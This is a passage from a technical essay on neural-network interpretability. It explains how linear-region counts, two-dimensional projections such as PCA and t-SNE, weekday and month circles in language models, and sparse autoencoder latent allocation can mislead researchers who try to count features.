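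crossings per unit length = β(n) × boundary area per unit volume

with β(n) = Γ(n/2) / (√π × Γ((n + 1)/2)), the constant given in *Estimation of surface area* (2020). "Area" here means (n − 1)-dimensional volume. In three dimensions β is 1/2, the same average of |cos θ| that appeared in the calculation for capillaries. In 784 dimensions it is about 0.028, because a random line runs nearly parallel to most patches, so one crossing per unit length corresponds to about 35 units of area per unit volume.

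Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in networks with random weights and offsets, the expected number of regions along a line segment is roughly proportional to the segment's length times the number of neurons. The expected boundary area per unit volume is also roughly proportional to the number of neurons. Earlier work had shown that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, but such growth requires neurons that switch on and off many times along the line. A neuron switches only a few times if its input changes at a moderate rate and its offset is random.

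They tested this on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 (784-pixel) images of handwritten digits, using lines through the origin and a training image. At the start of training there was about one region per neuron. The number fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value.

Crofton's formula averages over random lines, but the proof averages over random networks, so the theorem applies to any line chosen independently of the weights. After training, the weights depend on the training images, so the theorem no longer automatically applies to a line through one of those images, and the evidence for such lines comes from the experiment instead.

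### Why the count on a plane is not the count in the full space

For a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, the boundaries are ordinary hyperplanes. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the classical formula for the number of regions in d dimensions, which adds up the binomial coefficients C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d). The same formula with a smaller d gives the number of regions on a line or plane:

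| Dimensions of the space or section | Regions with 16 neurons | Regions with 192 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a line) | 17 | 193 |
| 2 (a plane) | 137 | 18,529 |
| 4 | 2,517 | about 56 million |
| 784 | 65,536 | about 6 × 10⁵⁷ |

In 784 dimensions, every combination of active and inactive neurons occurs somewhere, which gives 2¹⁶ regions for 16 neurons and 2¹⁹² for 192. An unbounded plane in general position crosses only 18,529 of the 2¹⁹² regions, and that number is the same whatever the network has learned.

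No correction factor can recover the number of regions in the full space from the count on a plane alone. Suppose the weight vectors of all 192 neurons lie in one two-dimensional subspace, so that the network ignores the other 782 directions. Each region then extends unchanged along those directions, and the full space contains 18,529 regions. A random plane also crosses 18,529 regions, the same number as in the network whose full space contains 6 × 10⁵⁷.

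Counting regions on random planes estimates the total size of the (n − 2)-dimensional creases where two neurons switch at once, much as counting capillary profiles estimates capillary length. Four edges meet where two boundary lines cross, and each edge has two ends, so there are about twice as many edges as crossings. By Euler's formula for plane figures, the number of regions is about the number of edges minus the number of crossings, so a large area with many crossings contains about as many regions as crossings. Each crossing is a point where the plane cuts through a crease. *Surface area and volume of excursion sets* (2022) states the version of Crofton's formula that applies here, in which the average number of times random planes meet an (n − 2)-dimensional object gives the object's size.

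Deeper networks have no such exact formula, but the number of regions still depends on dimension. In their second paper, Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under certain conditions on the weights and offsets, the expected number of regions per unit volume is at most (T × number of neurons)^n / n!, where T is a constant and the number of neurons is at least n. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, counted every region in small trained networks. Networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each averaged about 223,000 regions with four inputs and 1.78 million, about eight times as many, with five.

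Another of their measurements, the estimated diameter of each network's partition, hardly changed. The diameter is the number of boundaries crossed on the shortest route between the two regions that are furthest apart. The estimates averaged 57.7 and 57.4 for the same two sets of networks.

The shape of the regions also depends on how many dimensions are viewed. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all weights, regions in d dimensions have at most 2d faces on average, however wide or deep the network is. The average can therefore be as high as 1,568 faces in a 784-dimensional space, but at most four sides on a plane.

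### Planes through chosen inputs

Researchers usually draw the plane through inputs of interest. Hanin and Rolnick chose three MNIST images, showing a 0, a 1 and a 2, and examined a square around them for a network with three layers of 64 neurons. They expected on the order of 192² regions, or about 40,000, and found roughly that many. For unbounded planes through the origin and two training images, their second paper gives a starting count of about half the square of the number of neurons.

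A random plane in this space would contain no training images. If a plane is drawn through three images, every other point on it is a weighted blend of them, such as a faint 0, 1 and 2 printed on top of each other. The regions that contain the chosen images always appear on the plane, however small they are. Those regions may also be unusual, because Gaines and Bi found that regions containing training data tend to have more neighbours than the average region.

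The choice of plane can change the count greatly. In a network with one layer of 192 neurons whose offsets are all zero, every boundary passes through the origin. A plane through the origin then shows 192 lines that meet at one point and form 384 wedge-shaped regions. A random plane that misses the origin shows 18,529 regions.

Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, used a plane through three images to compare training methods. On MNIST, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and 88.0 percent accuracy. SimCLR, a method that trains the network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, had 4,297 regions and 83.5 percent accuracy. Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that such self-supervised methods need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy.

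The comparison suggests that SimCLR divides this part of the plane more coarsely, but it does not show how many regions either network has in 784 dimensions, or how finely it divides the space in the other 782 directions. Muthivhi and van Zyl also report the size of the regions, but this adds little, because the polygons fill a window of limited area and so get smaller as their number grows. For all seven methods on MNIST, the number of regions multiplied by their reported size is between about 1,200 and 1,500, although the number itself varies by a factor of 3.5.

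They treat the number of sides as a further sign of complexity. But a polygon has at least three sides, and by Gaines and Bi's theorem the average on a plane is at most four, apart from effects at the edge of the window. All seven methods gave averages between 3.52 and 3.57. A measure with so little room to vary is of little use for comparing the methods.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) had earlier applied the same geometry to internal activations in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, which proposed describing networks by groups of neighbouring polytopes instead of directions. They drew a plane through the activation vectors for images of a banana, a coffee cup and a projector in a late layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, where each vector has 40,768 numbers. At each point of a 4,096 × 4,096 grid on the plane, they recorded which later neurons were active.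 The polytope boundaries were densest between the three images.

One plane through three images is only an illustration, so Black and colleagues also compared many pairs of images. For each pair, they counted the neurons whose on/off state differed and divided by the distance between the two activation vectors. This density was lower for images of the same class than for images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network. This supports the idea that training concentrates boundaries between classes. The measure can undercount crossings, because a neuron that switches on and then off again between two images is not counted, but they saw a similar pattern when they followed the path between the images.

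Neither experiment counted features. Black and colleagues suggested that a feature might be a group of nearby polytopes with similar effects, so even after counting every polytope, researchers would still have to decide how to group them. They also found directions in GPT-2 Small, a language model, that mostly had a single meaning across many polytopes. They were unsure whether their approach was worth its extra complexity. GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so it has no sharp boundaries to count unless researchers impose a threshold.

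## What two-dimensional plots of activations preserve and distort

A scatter plot of activation vectors is a projection, so it includes every recorded vector, whereas a section of a high-dimensional space misses nearly everything in the space. A count of the clusters on the plot can still be wrong, because separate clusters may overlap, the chosen plane may show some features more clearly than others, and some plotting methods create gaps that are not in the data.

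### Clusters that merge

The squared distance between two points is the sum of the squared differences along the n axes. Projecting onto a randomly oriented plane keeps two of n equivalent directions, so on average it keeps 2/n of the squared distance.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and its activation vectors form two clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, with their centres 20 apart. In the full space, practically no vector lies nearer to the wrong centre. Projected onto a random plane, each cluster still has a standard deviation of 1, but the centres are typically only 20 × √(2/4,096) ≈ 0.44 apart. Assigning each plotted point to the nearer centre would be correct about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

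Very few random planes do much better. The chance that a plane preserves more than a fraction x of the squared distance between the centres is (1 − x)^((n−2)/2), so only about 1 plane in 170 puts them at least one standard deviation apart. Plotting two neurons against each other gives similar results if the clusters differ in a direction unrelated to the neuron axes.

Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved more generally that if most vectors in a high-dimensional data set have about the same length, and most pairs are nearly at right angles, then most low-dimensional projections look Gaussian, or bell-shaped. For example, a cube in 4,096 dimensions whose corners have coordinates of −1 or 1 has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ corners, all isolated points. But a corner's position along a random line is a weighted sum of its 4,096 coordinates, and such sums follow a bell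 curve.

A round blob in a projection onto a random plane is therefore almost no evidence that the activations lack clusters. The theorem may not apply when a few directions dominate the activations, because vectors that share a large component are not close to perpendicular.

Projection onto a plane can reduce the distance between two vectors but never increase it. If two groups of recorded vectors are clearly apart on the plot, they are therefore at least as far apart in the full space.

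A plane fitted to labels has to be tested on vectors that were not used to fit it, because it can separate the labeled groups even when the labels are random. In 4,096 dimensions, if there are at most 4,097 vectors in general position, then however they are divided into two groups, some direction separates one group from the other.

### What principal component analysis selects

Researchers seldom use random planes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A PCA plot usually shows the first two. In the example above, if the clusters have the same number of points, the variance is 1 + 10² = 101 along the line between their centres and 1 in every direction at right angles to it. Given enough data, PCA finds the direction of that line first.

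The method is less helpful when features compete for the two axes. If a feature has strength s when active and is active on a share p of tokens, it contributes a variance of s²p(1 − p) along its direction. Suppose three features switch on independently and have directions at right angles:

| Feature | Strength when active | Share of tokens | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 5 | 20% | 4.00 |
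| French | 4 | 10% | 1.44 |
| Chemistry | 10 | 1% | 0.99 |

The PCA plot shows the code and French features. The chemistry feature is by far the strongest when active, but it is active too rarely to define one of the plot's axes, so a chemistry token appears at exactly the same point as it would without that feature.

Suppose further training raises the strength of the chemistry feature from 10 to 13 and changes nothing else. The feature's variance rises to 1.67, and it displaces French from the plot. A researcher comparing the two plots would see a chemistry cluster appear and a French cluster vanish, although both models have the same three features. The chemistry cluster corresponds to the extra profiles that enlarged cells leave on a section.

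Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain recordings. Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022), in *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, warn that neurons with high firing rates also tend to have high variance, so PCA may mostly describe the most active neurons.

In language models, the circle of weekdays appears in different principal components depending on the data set. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and at many layers the circle lay in the first two components. When they rebuilt activations from a group of sparse autoencoder latents, the circle usually lay in the second and third components, because the first measured the activation's intensity.

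In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) used prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days. Clock time dominated the first principal component, and the weekdays formed a circle in the second and third. A standard plot of the first two components would have shown this circle edge-on, with days on its near and far sides overlapping.

PCA can also produce curves that look more meaningful than they are. In a random walk through a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, each step goes in a new random direction, so the walk has no overall shape. Yet its position on the first principal component follows half a cosine wave, cos θ, as θ goes from 0 to π over the walk, and its position on the second follows cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the plot shows a smooth parabola. This curve shows only that positions close together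 in the sequence are also close together in space. A researcher might reasonably mistake it for the main structure of the data, because the two components contain about 61 and 15 percent of the variance.

Curves of this kind appear in real models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied words that lie along a scale, such as years. They assumed that how often two such words occur together depends only on the interval between them, and proved that each principal component of the word vectors is then a sine or cosine wave along the scale. Plotting any two components gives a looping figure called a Lissajous curve, and the predicted curves closely matched those of trained word vectors. The curves are real properties of the vectors, but the tendency of nearby years to appear in the same texts is enough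 to explain them.

### How t-SNE and UMAP arrange points

PCA projects the activations onto a plane. The methods t-SNE and UMAP instead position each point individually, so they can create gaps that don't appear in any such projection.

t-SNE first converts distances in the full space into probabilities. If d_ij is the distance between points i and j, then

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

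where the sum covers all points other than i. The algorithm sets the width σ_i separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity, and 30 is a common value. Averaging the two directions gives one affinity p_ij for each pair. On the plane, t-SNE gives each pair an affinity q_ij proportional to 1/(1 + squared distance), and then moves the points to reduce

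Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

The area of a cluster is hard to interpret because of the widths σ_i. If one cluster is ten times as wide as another but has the same number of points, its σ_i are ten times as large and its affinities are the same, so the two clusters look about equally large on the plot. The problem with spacing comes from the cost function. Separating two close neighbours raises the cost a lot, but for a distant pair p_ij is almost zero, so the cost barely changes whether the plot puts them 20 or 40 units apart.

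UMAP links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and adjusts the weights of the links to the local density. It then pulls linked points together on the plane and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. These steps make area and spacing in the plot unreliable.

A two-dimensional plot can even show the wrong number of clusters. In *Mind the Gaps*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) scattered 3,000 points uniformly at random through a square slab whose thickness was one thousandth of its side. The obvious way to plot these points is to ignore the thickness, as PCA does. t-SNE, at a perplexity of 30, instead split them into clusters with empty regions between them.

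A t-SNE plot can also merge clusters that are separate in the original data. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) points out that earlier work had proved only that t-SNE pulls the points of each cluster together. That alone does not guarantee a readable plot, because the shrunken clusters could all overlap.

In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) asked how much a clustered plot reveals about the strength of the clusters in the data. They rely mainly on the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the affinities p(j|i), and therefore the plot, unchanged. In the formula for p(j|i), the addition multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels.

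Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes these distances to about 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score, a common measure of separation, is a point's mean distance to the nearest other cluster minus its mean distance to the rest of its own cluster, divided by the larger of the two. It falls from 0.67 to 0.04, but t-SNE produces the same plot from both sets of distances.

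Bergam and colleagues proved that for any data set with a defined silhouette score, and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" data set whose score is that fraction of the original but which has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. They built an impostor for a well-known set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers, and its plot was nearly indistinguishable from the original's.

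Whether the word "exaggerates" in their title is accurate depends on how one measures separation. The impostor cells keep the original ranking of all distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours as before. High-dimensional noise has a similar effect in ordinary data. In the earlier example of two clusters in 4,096 dimensions, the distance between two vectors is typically 90.5 within a cluster and 92.7 across clusters, which gives a silhouette score of only about 0.02. Yet it is easy to tell which cluster a vector belongs to. If t-SNE drew these clusters far apart, the plot would show the correct number of clusters but overstate the distance between them.

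The same paper also reports more serious distortions, which arise when all distances are nearly equal and tiny differences determine the plot. Bergam and colleagues very slightly changed the distances between 200 equidistant points and got strikingly different plots from data sets whose squared distances differed by at most about 1 percent. They proved that suitable changes of this kind, however small, can produce any plot that t-SNE can produce. A reader cannot tell from the plot alone whether such differences are signal or noise.

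They also ruined a t-SNE plot that had correctly separated two high-dimensional clusters by adding one point at the mean of all the data. With the numbers used above, such a point would be about 65 from every other vector, while the other vectors are at least about 90 from each other. It becomes the nearest neighbour of every other point and links the two clusters.

Outliers create a further problem for anyone looking for rare features. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as far away from all the others, whatever the data look like. In practice, it often absorbed remote outliers into the nearest-looking cluster. A t-SNE plot could therefore hide a handful of tokens that activate a rare feature, even if they are far from everything else in activation space.

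Biologists have debated these plots for longer than interpretability researchers have, because they use them to identify cell types. Bergam and colleagues cite Chari and Pachter (2023), who tested t-SNE and UMAP on single-cell genetic data and found that they heavily distort distances and often misrepresent neighbourhoods and clusters. They also cite a 2026 proof by Snoeck and colleagues that any method limited to a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all inputs, so choosing a better algorithm would not remove the problem.

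### What the plots are good for

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that t-SNE recovers clusters that are sufficiently well separated, and later work extended the guarantee to many cluster shapes. If the algorithm ran properly and the plot shows no separate groups, a researcher can therefore rule out very well separated clusters, but not moderately separated ones.

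Most defenders of these plots claim only that they show which points are close neighbours and suggest hypotheses to test by other means. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) uses them this way for image networks. It plots a layer's activations in two dimensions, and a user may notice that two shark classes overlap or that the dog class falls into several clusters. Either pattern could be an artefact of the projection, which can merge separate groups or split a single one. The tool therefore also shows how much the sets of active channels overlap for each pair of images, a measure that does not depend on the plot. If two groups of dog images activate different channels, the split between them is real.

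A second safeguard is to measure the quality of the plot, but these measures can miss distortions. Trustworthiness measures whether the neighbours of a point on the plot are also its neighbours in the full space. Ros and colleagues obtained a trustworthiness of 0.9999 out of 1 for the uniform square that t-SNE broke into clusters. The score is almost perfect because points in the same cluster are also neighbours in the full space, and the measure is barely affected by the false gaps between clusters.

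Ros and colleagues proposed a different measure, which connects the plotted points into triangles and compares each triangle's area in the plot with its area in the original space. On a scale from 0 for no distortion to 1, the t-SNE plot of the square scored 0.78 and the PCA plot 0.001. Another example used 3,250 points in 700 dimensions. One layout had more false holes than the other but had a better score on stress, a standard measure of errors in distance.

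*LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite error in plots of language-model activations. A measure based on distances may give a plot a low score even though its clusters match those in the full space, because neither PCA nor UMAP is guaranteed to preserve distances. Measures based on neighbours check a chosen number of them, and if that number does not fit the size of the clusters, points near a cluster's edge score badly. The tool clusters the activations both in the plane and in the full space, and shows where the results differ. For counting clusters, this comparison is more direct than any overall quality score, although the count in the full space still depends on the clustering method.

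### Is the circle of months one feature or twelve?

A plot can be accurate without showing how many features there are. Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension, and their best-known examples are circles for the days of the week and the months of the year.

They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible because they vary independently. So would a code with a separate direction for each dog breed, because only one breed is active at a time. If no such split exists, they treat the whole as one multi-dimensional feature.

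To find candidates, they grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, because many latents can together represent a single circle. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, plots of some groups showed the days or months in calendar order around a circle. These groups were among the least reducible on the measures they used.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, obtained a similar circle from twelve separate features. They trained a small network to compress 10,000 inputs into 1,000 dimensions and then rebuild them. Each input was 1 if a certain word occurred in a Wikipedia passage and 0 if it did not. Each month was a separate input, yet when they applied PCA to the twelve directions the network had learned for the months, the first two components showed a circle in calendar order.

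The months form a circle in the plot because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. If neighbouring months have similar directions, the presence of one helps the network reconstruct the others, so the overlap between features is useful instead of harmful. A linear decoder recovered 98 percent of the variance in the months' values. Twelve values that vary even partly independently cannot all be read from two numbers, so the twelve directions must extend well beyond the plane of the plot, and the circle is only their projection onto it.

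Karkada and colleagues reached a compatible result by a different method. They derived the circle of months from the same assumption about intervals that gave the curves for years. At moderate numbers of dimensions, the circle remained even after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the seasons.

The reducibility measures do not settle whether the weekdays in GPT-2 are separate features, because Engels and colleagues applied them to two-dimensional projections. One measure is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band, and a large share indicates separate features. If seven equally common weekdays each had their own direction at right angles to the rest, a flat band in the full space could contain six of the seven points, or 86 percent, and the measure would correctly indicate separate features.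 But a suitable projection would send the same points to the corners of a regular heptagon, where a narrow band holds at most two of them, or 29 percent, so the seven separate features would look much more like one irreducible circle. Neither paper works through this case. It shows that a two-dimensional projection is the wrong place to decide whether features are separate, but it does not show that the weekdays in GPT-2 are.

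The result of Prieto and colleagues also shows only what is possible. Their network is far simpler than a language model, and when they gave it more dimensions, the months moved to right angles to one another and the circle disappeared. They point out that other circles have a different origin. Networks trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, develop circles even though no two numbers in their training data are correlated. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions for the relevant sines and cosines, such a network still answered 94 percent of questions correctly. When they removed only those directions, it answered 3 percent correctly. These circles do hold the coordinates with which the network calculates, but they look the same on a plot as the circle of months.

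### What the causal tests showed

Shi and colleagues distinguish the claim that a feature is present in a network's activations from the stronger claim that the network uses it. A plot can support only the first claim, so Engels and colleagues also changed the activations and observed the effect on the network's answers.

They used 49 questions about weekdays and 144 about months, such as "Four months from January is". For each layer, they fitted a plane in which the named days or months lay around a circle. They used only the first five principal components for this, because in the full activation space a few dozen prompts would fit a circle whatever their content. They then moved the activation on this plane, for example from Monday's position to Thursday's, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this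 shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt.

The experiment shows that a plane with a circle on it can supply the day or month information the model needs to answer these questions. It does not distinguish one circular feature from seven separate features with directions in that plane, because moving the activation from Monday's position to Thursday's would also switch off a Monday feature and switch on a Thursday feature.

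Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. Seven separate detectors spaced evenly around the plane would behave the same way, because the detector nearest in angle always responds most strongly. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly.

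If models used the circle as a clock face, they would add three days by moving three sevenths of the way around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested this in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), using Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of one of the models Engels and colleagues used. The model represents the month named in the question on a circle. But when asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 as an ordinary number, at layer 18, and later converts 14 into February. A circle for the answer first appears at the relevant position in layers 22 to 25.

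The strongest evidence comes from swapping activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues moved the internal sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved sums from month questions into addition prompts, the model answered with the matching number in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced them to a position on a twelve-month circle.

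Just 28 neurons in that layer do most of the adding. Without them, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95 to 24 percent. These neurons use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and questions that involve adding forwards, and they did not determine how the model turns a sum of 14 into February.

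Some of this evidence depends on a disputed method. To locate the sum, Feucht and colleagues trained a search procedure to find directions in which swapping activations changes the answer as expected. Makelov and colleagues had argued in 2023 that such a search can find directions that change the answer but aren't the ones the model normally uses. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argued that the definition of an illusion was so broad that it also covered good explanations, and that the reported cases came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. The finding about addition does not depend entirely on this dispute, because directions fitted only to ordinary sums also steered the answers about months, though only when amplified tenfold.

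The number of features also depends on whether the positions between two days mean anything. A continuous circle would be one feature with a large extent, while seven isolated points could just as well be seven features. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, and took this as evidence for a continuous representation of time. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved activations along a curve fitted through the seven days and found that the model's output changed smoothly. They concluded that the geometry of the activations constrains the model's behaviour.

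Gupta and colleagues repeated both tests and concluded instead that the model represents the time of day, but not along the circle. The time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the hour the model predicted in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same length in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

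They also found that how smoothly the output changes depends on the layer. At layer 28, near the output, moving the activation around the circle changed the model's predictions gradually. At layer 2, the predictions hardly changed near each day's position on the circle but changed rapidly between those positions. When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, the activation usually stayed close to the direction of one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle. A separate Monday feature would behave this way if its strength fell as Monday became less certain.

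Ordinary text can make the seven weekday groups look continuous. Gupta and colleagues plotted weekday tokens from about 33,000 web excerpts and found that the points for a single day were scattered over 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared.

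The evidence for seven separate states is fairly strong for weekdays, but Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are already discrete and that a concept such as colour might give a different result. They also acknowledge that the steps at layer 2 come partly from the model's predictions of weekday names. A researcher counting features from the weekday plot could defend a count of one or seven, depending on whether a feature is defined as the whole arrangement or as each part that can vary separately.

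### Reading one direction at a time

Many researchers examine one neuron or direction at a time instead of using plots. They run a large body of text through the model, list the sentences that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for something they have in common. Geometrically, they are projecting all the activation vectors onto a line and looking only at the points at one end.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this procedure on BERT, an early language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. A neuron in the final layer often seemed to respond to one clear theme, but its top examples from a different body of text could suggest a different theme.

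Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the data, since any common body of text covers only a small fraction of possible English sentences. If similar sentences lie close together, the vectors furthest out along almost any line will tend to come from the same few neighbourhoods. A different body of text fills different neighbourhoods, so the theme changes. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating such studies on several data sets.

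The same reasoning would apply to directions picked at random, so the number of features counted would depend on how many directions were tried. Suppose that half of all random directions had top sentences with a recognisable theme. If such a theme were enough to make a direction a feature, a million random directions would yield about 500,000 features, and two million would yield about twice as many.

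## How the number of dictionary latents depends on a feature's extent and strength

Training places an SAE's latents where they help to rebuild the activations, so a latent is less arbitrary than a random direction. If each latent matched one feature, a researcher could count features by counting latents. But an SAE can also lower its loss by using several latents for one feature. If every latent responds to exactly one feature, then

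number of latents = number of features found × mean number of latents per feature

This equation has the same form as the profile-count formula, with latents per feature in place of cell height. It is true by definition, so the comparison with tissue is useful only if the number of latents per feature depends on the feature's size.

### Why one circle can take up 24 latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1. The circle is a single feature with a large extent, like an idealised version of the weekday circle. Their loss penalised the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty), while the loss for Gemma Scope 2 penalised the number of nonzero activations (an L0 penalty).

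Four latents that point right, up, left and down are enough to rebuild every point exactly. The rightmost point needs 1 unit of the right-pointing latent. A point halfway between right and up needs 0.71 units each of the right-pointing and up-pointing latents, so its activations sum to 1.41 and its penalty is 41 percent higher. With eight latents, that point has its own latent and needs only 1 unit.

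In an idealised calculation, the loss falls as latents are added. If the two nearest of n evenly spaced latents reconstruct each point exactly, their activations sum to tan(π/n)/(π/n) on average, which falls as n grows. Under an L0 penalty, using only the nearest latent and accepting some error may give a lower loss, and this error also shrinks as n grows.

| Latents on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Mean sum of activations, exact reconstruction | Mean squared error, nearest latent only |
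|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 | 0.006 |

A real encoder cannot produce the exact activations this calculation assumes, but the trained SAEs behaved similarly. When Michaud and colleagues increased the number of latents from 4 to 8 and then 24, each latent responded to a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly. The circle could take up dozens of latents before the loss levelled off.

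At a fixed spacing of 15 degrees, a feature that covers half the circle needs about 12 latents and one that covers the whole circle needs 24. The number of latents is then proportional to the feature's extent, much as the number of profiles is proportional to a cell's height. But the spacing itself depends on how much the SAE would gain by using the same latents elsewhere.

### How a dictionary divides its latents among features

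Michaud and colleagues describe this trade-off with a model that Ari Brill had developed for the scaling of neural networks. They assume that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features occupy directions at right angles to one another, so the losses of the features simply add up. If feature i is active on a share pᵢ of inputs and has nᵢ latents, the expected loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

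where Lᵢ(n) is the lowest loss that n latents can achieve on feature i when it is active. They also assume that training finds the division of the N available latents that makes this sum smallest.

For a feature that is either on or off, the first latent reduces the loss from 1 to λ, the penalty for one active latent, and adding more latents doesn't reduce it further. The best dictionary then has one latent for each of the N most common features, so the number of latents equals the number of features found.

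Adding more latents to a manifold may keep reducing the loss. Suppose every feature has the same loss curve, L(n) = n^(−β), where n is its number of latents, and the frequency of the i-th most common feature is pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)). A larger α means frequency falls more steeply with rank. A small β means the loss on a manifold falls slowly as latents are added, so even the ten-thousandth latent helps a little.

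In the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the loss by the same amount on any feature that already has some. On feature i the reduction is about pᵢ × β × nᵢ^(−(1+β)). Setting this equal for all features gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

The rarest feature found has about one latent. If β is larger than α, then γ is below 1 and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, then γ is above 1 and the sum of i^(−γ) over all features is finite. Each common feature then keeps a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes, so nᵢ = c × N × i^(−γ) for some constant c. Setting nᵢ to 1 gives the rank of the rarest feature found, and therefore the number D of features found:

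D ∝ N^(1/γ) = N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73. A dictionary with ten times as many latents therefore represents only about 5.4 times as many features, and the mean number of latents per feature rises by 85 percent. In a very wide dictionary, about 30 percent of all latents represent the most common feature.

The number of latents depends on a feature's frequency as well as its extent. With β = 0.1, a feature twice as common as another gets about 1.9 times as many latents. The model leaves out differences in strength, but they are easy to add. Squared error grows with the square of a feature's strength. If the whole loss curve scales the same way, doubling a feature's strength has the same effect as quadrupling its frequency, and the feature gets about 3.5 times as many latents.

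Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature is a manifold and all others are on or off, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a simulated SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents represented the manifold. The mean was about 33 latents per feature, although every feature except the manifold had only one.

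The allocation rule explains the size of this effect. With β = 0.1, the last of n latents on the manifold reduces the loss by about 0.1 × n^(−1.1), in units where the most common feature has frequency 1. A latent for the rarest of D on/off features reduces it by D^(−1.5). If the two reductions are equal and n + D is 100 million, D is about 3.3 million.

### Whether real dictionaries tile without limit

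Michaud and colleagues did not settle whether real SAEs are in this regime, which they call pathological. They consider one of their experiments the strongest evidence that real SAEs are not. When they drew points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, instead of all at distance 1, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. A circle would then take about four latents, however wide the dictionary. These latents probably point in the positive and negative directions along a set of axes.

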